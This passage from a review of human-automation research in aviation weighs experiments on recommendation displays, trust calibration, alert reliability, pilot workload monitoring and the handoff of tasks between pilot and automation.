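Suppose the aircraft in the storm example can divert to any of three airports. Airport A is close to the original destination, so passengers would have the shortest onward journey. Airport B is farther from the destination, and Airport C is the closest to the aircraft.

In the first version, the software ranks airport A first. The pilot opens the details and sees good weather, a long runway and 2,200 kg of fuel on arrival, 200 kg more than the crew wanted. Nothing looks wrong, so the pilot accepts the recommendation.

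But the software does not account for other traffic. The destination is about to close, and many other crews heading there will also want to land at A. If the aircraft has to wait 30 minutes, it will burn another 1,200 kg and land with 1,000 kg, which is below its reserve.

In the second version, the software recommends nothing. It shows the options and how much room for error each one leaves:

| Airport | Flight time | Fuel on arrival | Longest wait that leaves enough fuel to reach another airport |
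|---|---|---|---|
| Original destination | 80 minutes | 1,400 kg | None |
| A | 60 minutes | 2,200 kg | 5 minutes |
| B | 50 minutes | 2,600 kg | 15 minutes |
| C | 30 minutes | 3,400 kg | 35 minutes |

The last column uses the crew's own limits, 1,100 kg of fuel in reserve and 900 kg to reach a second airport. This display also leaves out the traffic, but it shows the pilot that A is a good choice only if the aircraft can land almost immediately, which is a reason to ask air traffic control about delays.

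The ranked answer mainly supports perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of awareness. The pilot sees which airport ranked first and a few facts about it, but the software handles comprehension and projection and shows only the result. The table supports comprehension, because it relates the fuel to each option, and projection, because the pilot can work out how a change would affect each plan.

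The table takes longer to read than the ranked list, and the pilot still has to think of the traffic. The list might well be the better display when there is smoke in the cabin and the pilot has only minutes to choose.

### The Delft helicopter experiment

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared similar kinds of support in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots flew between three targets while avoiding areas of bad weather, with spare fuel for 4 km of detours. They used three versions of a map.

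The plain version showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory version also suggested the shortest safe route the software could find. The third version showed all the safe turning points the software had found, with ellipses marking how many kilometres a turn there would add, and left the choice to the pilot.

The software behind the two advanced versions had the same two weaknesses. It considered only routes with a single turn, and it ignored any weather that appeared during the flight. The researchers created a situation to expose each weakness. In one, the shortest route went through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, new weather appeared across the suggested route, so that it became shorter to go around the other side. Each pilot faced both situations with each display, which made 16 unusual situations per display. These are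 the numbers in which pilots chose the best route:

| Display | Gap in the weather | New weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Suggested route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| All feasible turning points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

Every pilot found the gap on the plain map. The advisory display contained everything on that map plus a suggestion, so the suggestion must have led most of them to overlook the better route. The software behind the third display also missed the gap, but seven of the eight pilots found it. An incomplete analysis did much less harm when the pilots still had to choose a route themselves.

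When new weather appeared, the pilots could see that the suggested route ran through it. Half of them still went in the suggested direction and added a detour around the weather. Friesen and colleagues think the old suggestion still influenced the pilots after they knew it was wrong. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the difference between displays was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

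The longer routes also used more fuel. When the seven pilots with usable fuel data used the advisory display in the new weather, three wrongly predicted that they could finish the leg. One made this mistake with the turning-point display, and none did with the plain map.

The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, particularly when new weather had made its advice wrong. Most did not realise they had chosen worse routes. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings and SART awareness ratings did not differ significantly between displays. A trial that relied on questionnaires would have favoured the advisory display, even though it led to the worst decisions.

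The experiment had only eight pilots, and the researchers deliberately chose situations that the software could not handle, so 6 out of 16 does not predict how often pilots would choose well in ordinary use. The suggested route helped when it was right. On the course with the gap, pilots never overestimated how much of the whole course they could complete when they used the suggested route, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the turning-point display.

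The turning-point display also did no better overall than the plain map, and some pilots found it laborious and hard to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion can make pilots overlook a better option, but much weaker evidence that showing them the limits improves their decisions.

### Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot's own plan

Researchers in Munich have compared the same two approaches for airline diversions. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, an early feedback study, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed two mock-ups to three experienced pilots over video calls. One gave unobtrusive hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, such as heavy traffic or a slippery runway. The other ranked the airports after the pilot had set the criteria.

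The pilots seemed to prefer the hints. They explained that they keep a backup plan ready throughout the flight, so they are already thinking about a diversion before an emergency begins. One had made only four or five diversions in 12 years and doubted that pilots would accept a system they used only for diversions. Another said that worrying about what the system had missed would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

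None of the three pilots flew with either mock-up. Their comments were useful for deciding what to test, but three opinions cannot show which design leads to better decisions.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran the test with 32 professional pilots, each flying alone in a desktop A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet had a map and a table of nearby airports, and eight pilots used each of four versions:

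- The plain version listed facts about the airports once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and suggested up to three.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems in yellow and red during normal flight, then adjusted the highlights to suit the emergency. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

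The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting with an answer and looking for objections to it. They expected continuous support to help pilots reason forwards, from the situation to a decision. The pilots' comments as they worked broadly matched this, though an interruption could disrupt their reasoning. After the engine failure in the first scenario, for example, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier plans no longer quite fitted.

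In that scenario, all but two pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was also the system's top recommendation. Compared with the plain version, pilots decided about 85 seconds faster with recommendations alone, 99 seconds faster with continuous support alone and 119 seconds faster with both. The evidence for an improvement was weakest for recommendations alone, and the three improvements did not differ significantly from one another.

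In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and all but one pilot chose Casablanca. Pilots with the combined version decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this was also fairly weak. Many in the combined group had already picked Casablanca for an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without that preparation had to check it first.

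The third scenario resembled the storm example. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not consider that many other flights would go there too. The researchers counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
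|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining pilots chose Berlin for other reasons. Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, and the versions did not differ significantly in decision time.

These figures support the claim that recommendations can narrow pilots' thinking. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and reasoned for themselves. But the effect looks smaller in the second column. Two pilots with the plain version avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic, so only three more pilots gave traffic as a reason with the plain version than with recommendations.

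The case for continuous support is even weaker. Two fewer pilots relied too heavily on it than on the recommendation version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also introduced a new bias by highlighting slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, which drew some pilots towards Hanover although they knew the runways were safe. Pilots also took the absence of highlights as confirmation of a choice they had already made, which could lead to omission errors when the system misses something.

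Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain version provided. Seventeen pilots favoured recommendations and 11 opposed them. Some pilots suggested that the system should show its decision only after the pilot has made one. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

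Zhang and colleagues did not test situational awareness directly. They also had each pilot work alone, so the experiment can't show whether a second pilot would have thought of the traffic in Hanover.

### Assistants now in testing

Several larger projects are developing assistants for real cockpits, but the results published so far are more about whether pilots like the assistants than about how the assistants affect pilots' decisions.

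In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in the European project JARVIS. According to DLR (2025), which ran the tests in a cockpit simulator, the assistant helped with air traffic control instructions on the ground, with awareness and decisions in cruise, and with preparations for landing. Each pilot flew three situations both with and without the assistant. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload, awareness and trust.

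The design is good for measuring workload and awareness together, and the sample is fairly large for this field. But DLR's November 2025 account gives no results, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the data as still under evaluation. Neither account mentions the assistant giving wrong or incomplete advice. Without such cases, the study could show whether AIR-DA helps when it works, but not how well pilots catch its mistakes.

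FlightGlobal reports that 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet with and without an AI assistant from Stanford University, partly to see how well they diagnosed ambiguous failures. Researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, according to a Stanford article (Beach, 2026).

DLR is also developing its own Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). It collects data from the aircraft and its surroundings, then rates possible diversion airports. Coloured icons summarise each airport's distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and operations, and the pilot can open a page with the underlying values. The pilot therefore gets a ranking along with some of the information needed to check it.

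*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extended IPAS to routine flights, where it warns of changes along the route and at the destination. Eighteen pilots tried it in a simulator, half of them with extra pages of explanation. On average, they rated its usability at about 75 out of 100, where any score above 68 is better than average. The explanations made almost no difference to how much the pilots trusted the system, but in the second session those who had them felt better informed about how far to trust it.

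Ternus wrote the system's messages by hand, because the AI for this function did not yet exist. The study is reasonable evidence that pilots find the interface usable, but given the Delft experiment, that should not be taken as evidence that they will make good decisions with it.

Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, worked on the part of IPAS that chooses an airport. They surveyed 46 people, who ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. To get enough training data, they recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios and used a formula to estimate which airport pilots would prefer in each. Their best model agreed with the formula 86% of the time. A model with simpler rules, which a pilot could read more easily, agreed 78% of the time.

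The 86% figure may be too high for new situations. There are exactly 7,140 ways to choose three airports from the original 36, so the test scenarios were probably new combinations of airports the model had seen in training. A model can also match pilots' estimated preferences without making a good decision. The survey covered factors such as fuel, wind and runway length but not traffic, so a model trained on it could make the same mistake as the system that recommended Hanover.

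### LISA and the language model

The clearest example of harmful advice comes from a comparison of two assistants for small aircraft. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 pilots attempt simulated take-offs on an extremely hot day from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. One group had LISA, which compares the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The control group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that the researchers had supplied with aircraft manuals and other aviation material.

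In the first scenario, the engine was running at 2,500 revolutions per minute, below the minimum of 2,650, and the safe response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot in the control group took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

In the second, the engine worked properly, but the wind favoured taking off towards rising ground. Pilots also needed to keep the wing flaps up, contrary to what most learn in training aircraft. All the pilots with LISA climbed to a safe height, compared with 36% of the control group.

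By then, nine of the 11 control pilots had stopped using the language model. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. Arnold and colleagues describe the crashes as the first simulated fatal accidents in which a language model's invented answer played a part.

Two crashes are too few to show how much the advice increased the risk. The percentages imply that five of the nine pilots who didn't use the model also crashed, and the wrong answer matched what most pilots already believed. Without that answer, though, the pilots who asked the model might have resolved their doubts by checking the aircraft's handbook. A newer language model might well give the right flap setting, but pilots who ask because they don't know the answer will still be unable to tell from the reply alone whether it is correct.

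There are also reasons for some caution about LISA's success. The test suited LISA well because the scenarios recreated real accidents and LISA was built around accident reports. The two assistants differed in the information they had, how briefly they presented it and whether the pilot had to ask for it, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. The researchers also did not test situational awareness, and a pilot who raises the flaps on LISA's recommendation may survive without understanding why.

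Still, LISA's warnings were also advice, and most pilots who received them did far better than the control group. One new pilot deliberately ignored the warnings, then blamed LISA for failing to prevent the accidents.

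## When do pilots trust monitoring and support systems too much or too little?

In the take-off experiment, the two pilots who crashed after the language model misled them seem to have trusted their assistant too much, while the one who ignored LISA's warnings seems to have trusted it too little. All three had to decide how far to believe a system before they could see whether it was right. A system that monitors pilots also requires them to judge whether its estimate of their mental state is correct, which is harder.

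### Calibrated trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the automation is in a given situation. Pilots who trust automation too much rely on it where it is likely to fail, and pilots who trust it too little reject good help.

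A pilot's trust in automation can be about right on average but wrong most of the time. Suppose an autopilot is excellent in clear air but poor when ice disrupts its airspeed readings. A pilot who always trusts it fairly well trusts it too little on most days and too much when ice disrupts the readings. Lee and See therefore also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it differs between the automation's functions and changes with conditions.

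Mator and Piper write in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that people who trust automation too little stop using it, which leaves them with more work and less attention to spare. People who trust it too much have low situational awareness and take over from it badly.

### What pilots report and what they do

Trust is an attitude, while reliance on automation is a behaviour that depends on other things besides trust. A pilot may trust the fuel software but calculate the fuel by hand because entering the new route would take longer. Another may doubt the software but use it because three other tasks are waiting.

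Pilots' answers to questionnaires about trust can differ from what they do. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which a display highlighted important data for pilots, but not always accurately. The display's reliability affected the outcome of the experiment but had no measurable effect on how much the pilots said they trusted it.

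Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which researchers used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores caught 53% of its failures and people with low scores caught 19%, although high scorers would be expected to catch fewer. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

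Gaze is closer to behaviour, but it does not reveal trust directly either. A pilot who trusts the automation completely may still scan an instrument because training requires it, and a pilot may look away because something else is more urgent. A better test of calibration is to vary the automation's reliability and see whether pilots change how they use it.

### False alarms and missed failures

An alerting system can give a false alarm, or it can miss a real problem. Designers can make one error less common by moving the alert's threshold, but this makes the other more common. They usually accept more false alarms to reduce misses. In 2001, Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms make people slower to respond when an alert sounds, while misses make them keep checking the instruments when it is silent.

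Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone along a route, searched for targets through its camera, and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alert, and another had an alert that was always right. Two more groups had alerts that were 60% reliable. One group's alert was prone to false alarms and the other's to misses, and both groups knew which error to expect.

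| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures caught, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay runs from the alert, or from the failure itself for the group with no alert.

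These results mostly fit Meyer's proposal. Pilots whose alert tended to miss failures responded as quickly as those with the perfect alert, but spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alert. Pilots whose alert tended to give false alarms took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots with no alert. Once they looked, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect alert, probably because they were checking whether the failure was real.

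When busy, pilots with either unreliable alert caught far fewer failures than those with no alert. The percentages are rough because each pilot had only ten failures and a handful of wrong alerts.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested aids that made many more errors. Thirty-two students did a tracking task with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One aid detected all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

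The researchers measured how well people distinguished failures from normal readings, on a scale where 0 means guessing. People with no aid scored 3.03, those whose aid missed failures scored 2.61, and those whose aid gave false alarms scored 2.04. The false-alarm group accepted 35% of the false alarms, whereas the group whose aid missed failures overlooked only 5% of those failures.

False alarms also made people trust the aid less when it gave no alert, even though it never missed a failure. In trials with no alert and no failure, they tracked worse than people with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would have checked every alert and ignored the gauge the rest of the time.

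The problem could be worse with workload monitors. In both experiments, more than half of the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms were correct, compared with 16% of those from the hypothetical overload monitor in the section on sensors. Pilots might well switch off such a monitor, or leave it on but stop responding to its alerts.

Whether designers should accept more misses to reduce false alarms depends on how much harm each error does. Missing an engine fire is worse than giving a dozen false warnings, but missing a minute of mild overload may do little harm. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a study of a system that automatically steers fighters away from the ground, uses the idea of a "nuisance budget", an allowance for unwanted activations. With a similar budget, designers of a workload monitor would have to decide how many false alarms pilots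 should have to tolerate.

### Why a good record can mislead

Too much trust can develop without warning because the automation seems to be working. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day.

In the drone experiment, the perfect alert cut the time pilots spent watching the gauges by more than half. This was sensible because the researchers had told them the alert was perfect. Working pilots have no such guarantee and must judge reliability partly from experience, which is a poor guide to rare errors.

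Suppose a cockpit assistant makes a dangerous error on one flight in 2,000, and a pilot makes 400 flights a year. The chance of a year with no such errors is (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰⁰, or about 82%. After five years, 37% of pilots would still not have seen an error. Their experience would be the same as with a perfect assistant, so it would give them no reason to keep checking.

But an airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 200 of these errors a year. If it collected reports of them, it could warn its pilots about the errors, since most would not have seen the assistant fail that year. It could also include the errors in simulator training so that pilots would practise catching them.

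### Believing a machine about one's own mind

A pilot using an adaptive system has to trust both the tasks it performs and its estimate of their workload. In the storm example, suppose the system estimates that the pilot's workload is too high and takes over the fuel calculations. The pilot can check the result by redoing the calculations, but has no similar way to check the workload estimate. They can consider how busy they feel, but overload may have impaired their ability to judge this.

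A European research project on letting one airline pilot fly alone in cruise gives some reasons to doubt pilots' self-assessment. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, warn that people misjudge their own sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, and may overestimate how well they can perform. Earlier in the project, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, analysed pilots' descriptions of this grogginess. Abnormal or incoherent responses made up 25% of the symptoms that pilots described in colleagues, but only 3% of those they described in themselves. This suggests that some symptoms are much easier to notice in someone else, although the figures come from a small sample of written answers and concern waking up, not overload.

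Yet a pilot who feels fine may have good reason to dismiss an alert. The hypothetical monitor produced about 11 correct alarm minutes and 59 false ones. Suppose pilots feel fine in 95% of the minutes when they are not overloaded and in 30% of the minutes when they are. They will then feel fine in about 56 of the false alarm minutes and three of the correct ones. If they ignore the alarm whenever they feel fine, they will be right to do so in about 95% of those minutes. In the other three, they are overloaded and don't know it, which is when the monitor could help most.

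Experience would not show pilots whether a workload alert was right, because a pilot who ignores one and lands safely may still have been overloaded. Pilots can eventually check a fuel prediction against the fuel gauge, but they have no similar instrument for checking workload.

A human colleague has an advantage here because they can explain what they have noticed. A monitor could do something similar by showing evidence that the pilot can check, such as two unanswered radio calls. Roelen and colleagues describe a Boeing system that displays a message when the crew has not used any of a set of cockpit controls for a certain time, which the pilot can easily verify. However, such evidence may appear only after some body signals have already changed.

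Pilots can also trust a monitor too much. If it gives no alerts during a long night, they may take that as proof that they are fit to continue and stop asking themselves whether they are tired.

### One unreliable drone among four

Distrust of one function might also spread to others. A pilot who has received several false overload alerts might start to doubt the fuel calculations, even if separate software produces them. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) reported that errors by one automated aid affected people's use of other aids in a simulated aviation task.

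According to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for this effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots watched the drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.

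The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other drones. The researchers also gave the drones different kinds of names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no clear difference.

With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons says other researchers need to replicate it. The result may differ from earlier ones because of the pilots' expertise, or because it is easier to keep track of which of four aircraft is faulty than which of several functions in one cockpit system. The study therefore doesn't show that pilots would keep their trust in a workload monitor separate from their trust in the automation it controls.

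If the result does hold for drones, it greatly affects how many a pilot can supervise. Suppose checking a drone takes 5% of a pilot's time if the pilot trusts it and 20% if not. Four trusted drones would take 20% of the pilot's time. Distrusting one would raise this to 35%, and distrusting all four would raise it to 80%, leaving little time for anything else. The pilot may also have other automation to supervise. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers fighters that manoeuvre themselves while the pilot handles other combat tasks, which would require the pilot to divide attention between those tasks and the aircraft.

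However, one drone's error is sometimes a reason to trust the others less. If its software misidentifies a target and all four drones run the same software, the others may well make the same mistake, so the pilot should trust them less for that task. A damaged sensor on one drone gives the pilot no reason to doubt the others. To calibrate their trust, pilots need to know what caused an error as well as which drone made it.

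### Who gets the data?

Pilots may refuse monitoring even if they think it is accurate. According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on how well it performs, how it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Purpose matters especially for sensors on the body, because the same recording could help a pilot in difficulty or help an employer decide whom to dismiss.

Zon and Roelen conclude that pilots would accept only non-invasive monitoring. In the researchers' view, this rules out EEG, electrocardiography (which records the heart's electrical activity), electrodes that track eye movements, and body thermometers. The conclusion seems to be their own judgement more than a survey result. Their project surveyed over 6,000 European pilots, but mainly about incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia and physical needs.

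If they are right, airlines could not use EEG and would have to measure heart rate with less accurate methods, such as wristbands or cameras. Even these might meet resistance. Roelen and colleagues point out that a camera constantly aimed at a pilot's face can feel intrusive even without physical contact.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) also call for great caution in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They accept that measuring pilots' workload, attention or fatigue could improve safety, but they want participation to be voluntary and oppose using the data for surveillance, punishment or commercial gain. Pilots already agree to airlines recording flight data on the condition that it stays confidential and is used only for safety. The associations want AI developers to obtain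 pilots' collective consent before using such data, and to compensate pilots if the data has commercial value.

Monitoring could be less effective if pilots fear the consequences. Roelen and colleagues estimate that medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licence. Pilots might similarly avoid or try to fool a monitor if its records could reach their employer.

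Deleting the records after each flight would remove much of that fear, but the evidence needed to find out how often the monitor is wrong would be lost. Keeping only volunteers' records might leave out the pilots with the most to lose.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) suggests that whether a system should monitor its users depends on the operator's culture and trust, and recommends future research on the question. Pilots might welcome a camera at an airline where they can report fatigue without penalty, but reject it at one where they can't.

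### The pilots' associations and the developers

ECA and IFALPA's broader concern about AI assistance is that pilots who depend on a system uncritically may neglect their own senses, which could be dangerous in a critical situation. They object to promoting trust in AI as a "branding exercise". In their view, trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of what the system can and can't do.

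The associations want AI to present options and never a fixed outcome. It should show how it selected the options and its confidence level for them. The pilot should then choose one or none, and start any action. The associations also worry that if responsibility is unclear, pilots may choose the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

Taken literally, these conditions seem to rule out adaptive automation that takes over a task without asking, even if the pilot could take it back. The associations have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs and authority, but the experiments on recommended routes and airports support their concern about over-reliance. There is less evidence that transparency will help pilots trust a system the right amount. In Ternus's study of the DLR assistant, for instance, extra explanations barely changed how much pilots trusted it.

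Developers justify these systems by pointing to human error and the amount of information in a modern cockpit. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could combine data from the aircraft, weather services and airports much faster than a crew can, then give the pilots short updates that would keep them involved as other systems became more automated. Its example is Honeywell's Anthem, a cockpit system still in development. Honeywell insists that the human is always the captain and that AI only supports the crew, and it plans to earn pilots' trust through expert review, demonstrations and flight tests.

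A US Navy tactics instructor made a similar argument for experience in *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, telling TWZ that pilots must be able to trust drones as much as human wingmen and would gain that trust by flying with the drones. Such flights should teach pilots what the drones normally do, but may not reveal rare failures. The appropriate level of trust in a drone might also be lower than in a human wingman for some tasks and higher for others.

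Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots between November 2024 and August 2025. About 52% trusted AI to assist with pilots' tasks, but only 17% would trust its decision as much as a human's, and 93% considered it important to be able to override the AI and stay involved. The paper's text overstates pilots' confidence in AI when it reports that 73% believed AI could make accurate, timely decisions, because that figure includes the 39% who gave a neutral answer.

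The survey's questions were about AI in general, and many of the pilots saw no clear distinction between AI and other automation. Their answers give some idea of how pilots might react to a new system, but can't show whether pilots trust a system too much or too little, because that depends on how reliable the system is.

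## How should control pass between pilot and automation?

A pilot who trusts an automated assistant the right amount may still make a mistake when the assistant takes over a task or hands one back. A handoff is voluntary if the pilot requests or agrees to it, and forced if the system makes it without the pilot's agreement. Designers also have to choose how transparent the automation is, meaning how much it shows of its state, its reasons and its next actions. Most researchers have recommended voluntary handoffs and transparent automation, but both give more work to a pilot who may already be overloaded.

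### Why the moment of transfer is risky

When a task passes between pilot and automation, the pilot has to shift attention, the pilot's understanding of who is now responsible has to match the automation's state, and whichever takes over needs up-to-date information about the task. All of this has to happen at about the same time.

Suppose software takes over the fuel calculations in the storm example while the pilot deals with the radio and the weather. The aircraft has 4,600 kg of fuel and is an hour from airport A, where it could wait five minutes and still have enough fuel to reach another airport. It then spends 20 minutes at a lower altitude to avoid turbulence, burning 50 kg a minute instead of 40, which leaves 3,600 kg. After another 40 minutes at the normal rate, it will arrive with 2,000 kg, the crew's minimum, so it can no longer wait.

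The software now hands the calculations back to the pilot, just as air traffic control asks the pilot to accept a five-minute delay. A pilot who remembers the fuel margin from 20 minutes ago, which was correct then, may agree and arrive 200 kg short, even though the software has made no error.

If it is unclear whether the pilot or the automation is responsible for a task, both may act on it, or neither may. Between two human pilots, the briefing and spoken acceptance that the FAA advises guard against this, but a system that reassigns a task silently omits both steps.

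### Asking first or acting first

The main argument for voluntary handoffs is that a pilot who has to agree to a change knows it is coming and can update their picture of the task beforehand. Voluntary handoffs also keep the pilot in charge. Vogl and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff and others, in which abrupt transfers disrupted communication and coordination while operators supervised simulated drones. They also cite a 2014 review by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes that linked forced handoffs to higher workload and lower trust.

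The main argument against requests is that deciding how to answer them is also work. If a request takes three seconds to read and answer, and two arrive every minute, they use a tenth of the pilot's time. An overloaded pilot might ignore the requests or agree to all of them without thinking, and agreeing without thinking would do little for awareness. The pilot might also refuse help because they don't realise they are overloaded. A forced handoff avoids these problems, but the pilot may have to work out afterwards what changed.

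One option in between is for the system to announce that it will take over the fuel calculations in ten seconds unless the pilot objects. That seems reasonable for taking work away, since a pilot too busy to answer probably needs the help. It would be a poor way to return work, because silence might mean that the pilot has not noticed. The software should keep doing the calculations until the pilot explicitly agrees to take them back.

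### How much should the automation show?

When pilots can't see what the automation is doing, working it out takes attention. Transparency can save them that effort and expose bad assumptions, such as those behind a diversion plan that ignores other traffic. But each extra display gives pilots more to read, and may distract them most when they are busiest.

A display could show a great deal about the automation and still leave out what matters for the flight. In the fuel example, the pilot mainly needs one line, such as "2,000 kg on arrival at A, no time to wait". A graph of the workload estimate that triggered the handoff would show why the software returned the task, but would not help the pilot decide about the delay.

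In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals about when and why control is shifting, and ample warning before a task returns to the pilot. These recommendations come largely from older theory. Because they found few experiments that varied both transparency and the type of handoff, Vogl and colleagues ran one.

### The US Army experiment

The 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Their four tasks were to turn off warning lights within five seconds, change radio settings when they heard their own callsign, use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handoff (voluntary or forced) and display (transparent or opaque). The order varied between aviators.

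#### A controller without sensors

Vogl and colleagues considered body signals too noisy to run such a system reliably, so they replaced the sensors with a computer model called IMPRINT, which estimates workload from the interference between simultaneous tasks. They used it to score all 192 possible combinations of task states. For example, if a light came on during a radio call while a fuel pump was not working, the controller used the score for that combination.

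When the score crossed an upper limit, the controller chose the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it chose a task to return to the pilot. Because the researchers had scripted each session, the controller could also predict workload five seconds ahead.

In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to make the change. In the forced sessions, the controller made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate and the limits, while the opaque display showed only the switches.

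This design separates the effects of handoffs from those of sensor errors. But the model gives a novice and an expert the same score for the same tasks, so the controller responded to task demands and not to the pilot's state. A real monitor would make mistakes, and pilots might value the chance to refuse a handoff even more as a result.

#### The results

These are the averages for the main measures. Higher scores are better in the first six rows.

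| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights (0 to 100) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio (0 to 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
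| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension and improved trust, and that transparent displays increased workload, reduced multitasking efficiency and lowered awareness. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, with more transparency in training, in quiet periods or when the pilot asks for it.

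The evidence for voluntary handoffs is fairly good. Comprehension was about 0.2 higher when handoffs were voluntary, and aviators did much better on the radio task. The automation scored about 80% on that task, so some of the improvement may have come from aviators handing over the radio when it suited them.

However, one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had moved the switches would remember this more easily, even without understanding the rest of the situation any better. Knowing what the automation has been doing is useful, but it is only part of comprehension. Voluntary handoffs also lowered perception by about 0.09, perhaps because deciding about them drew attention from the lights and gauges.

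#### Did transparency do harm?

The evidence against transparent displays is much weaker, and some of it seems to point the other way.

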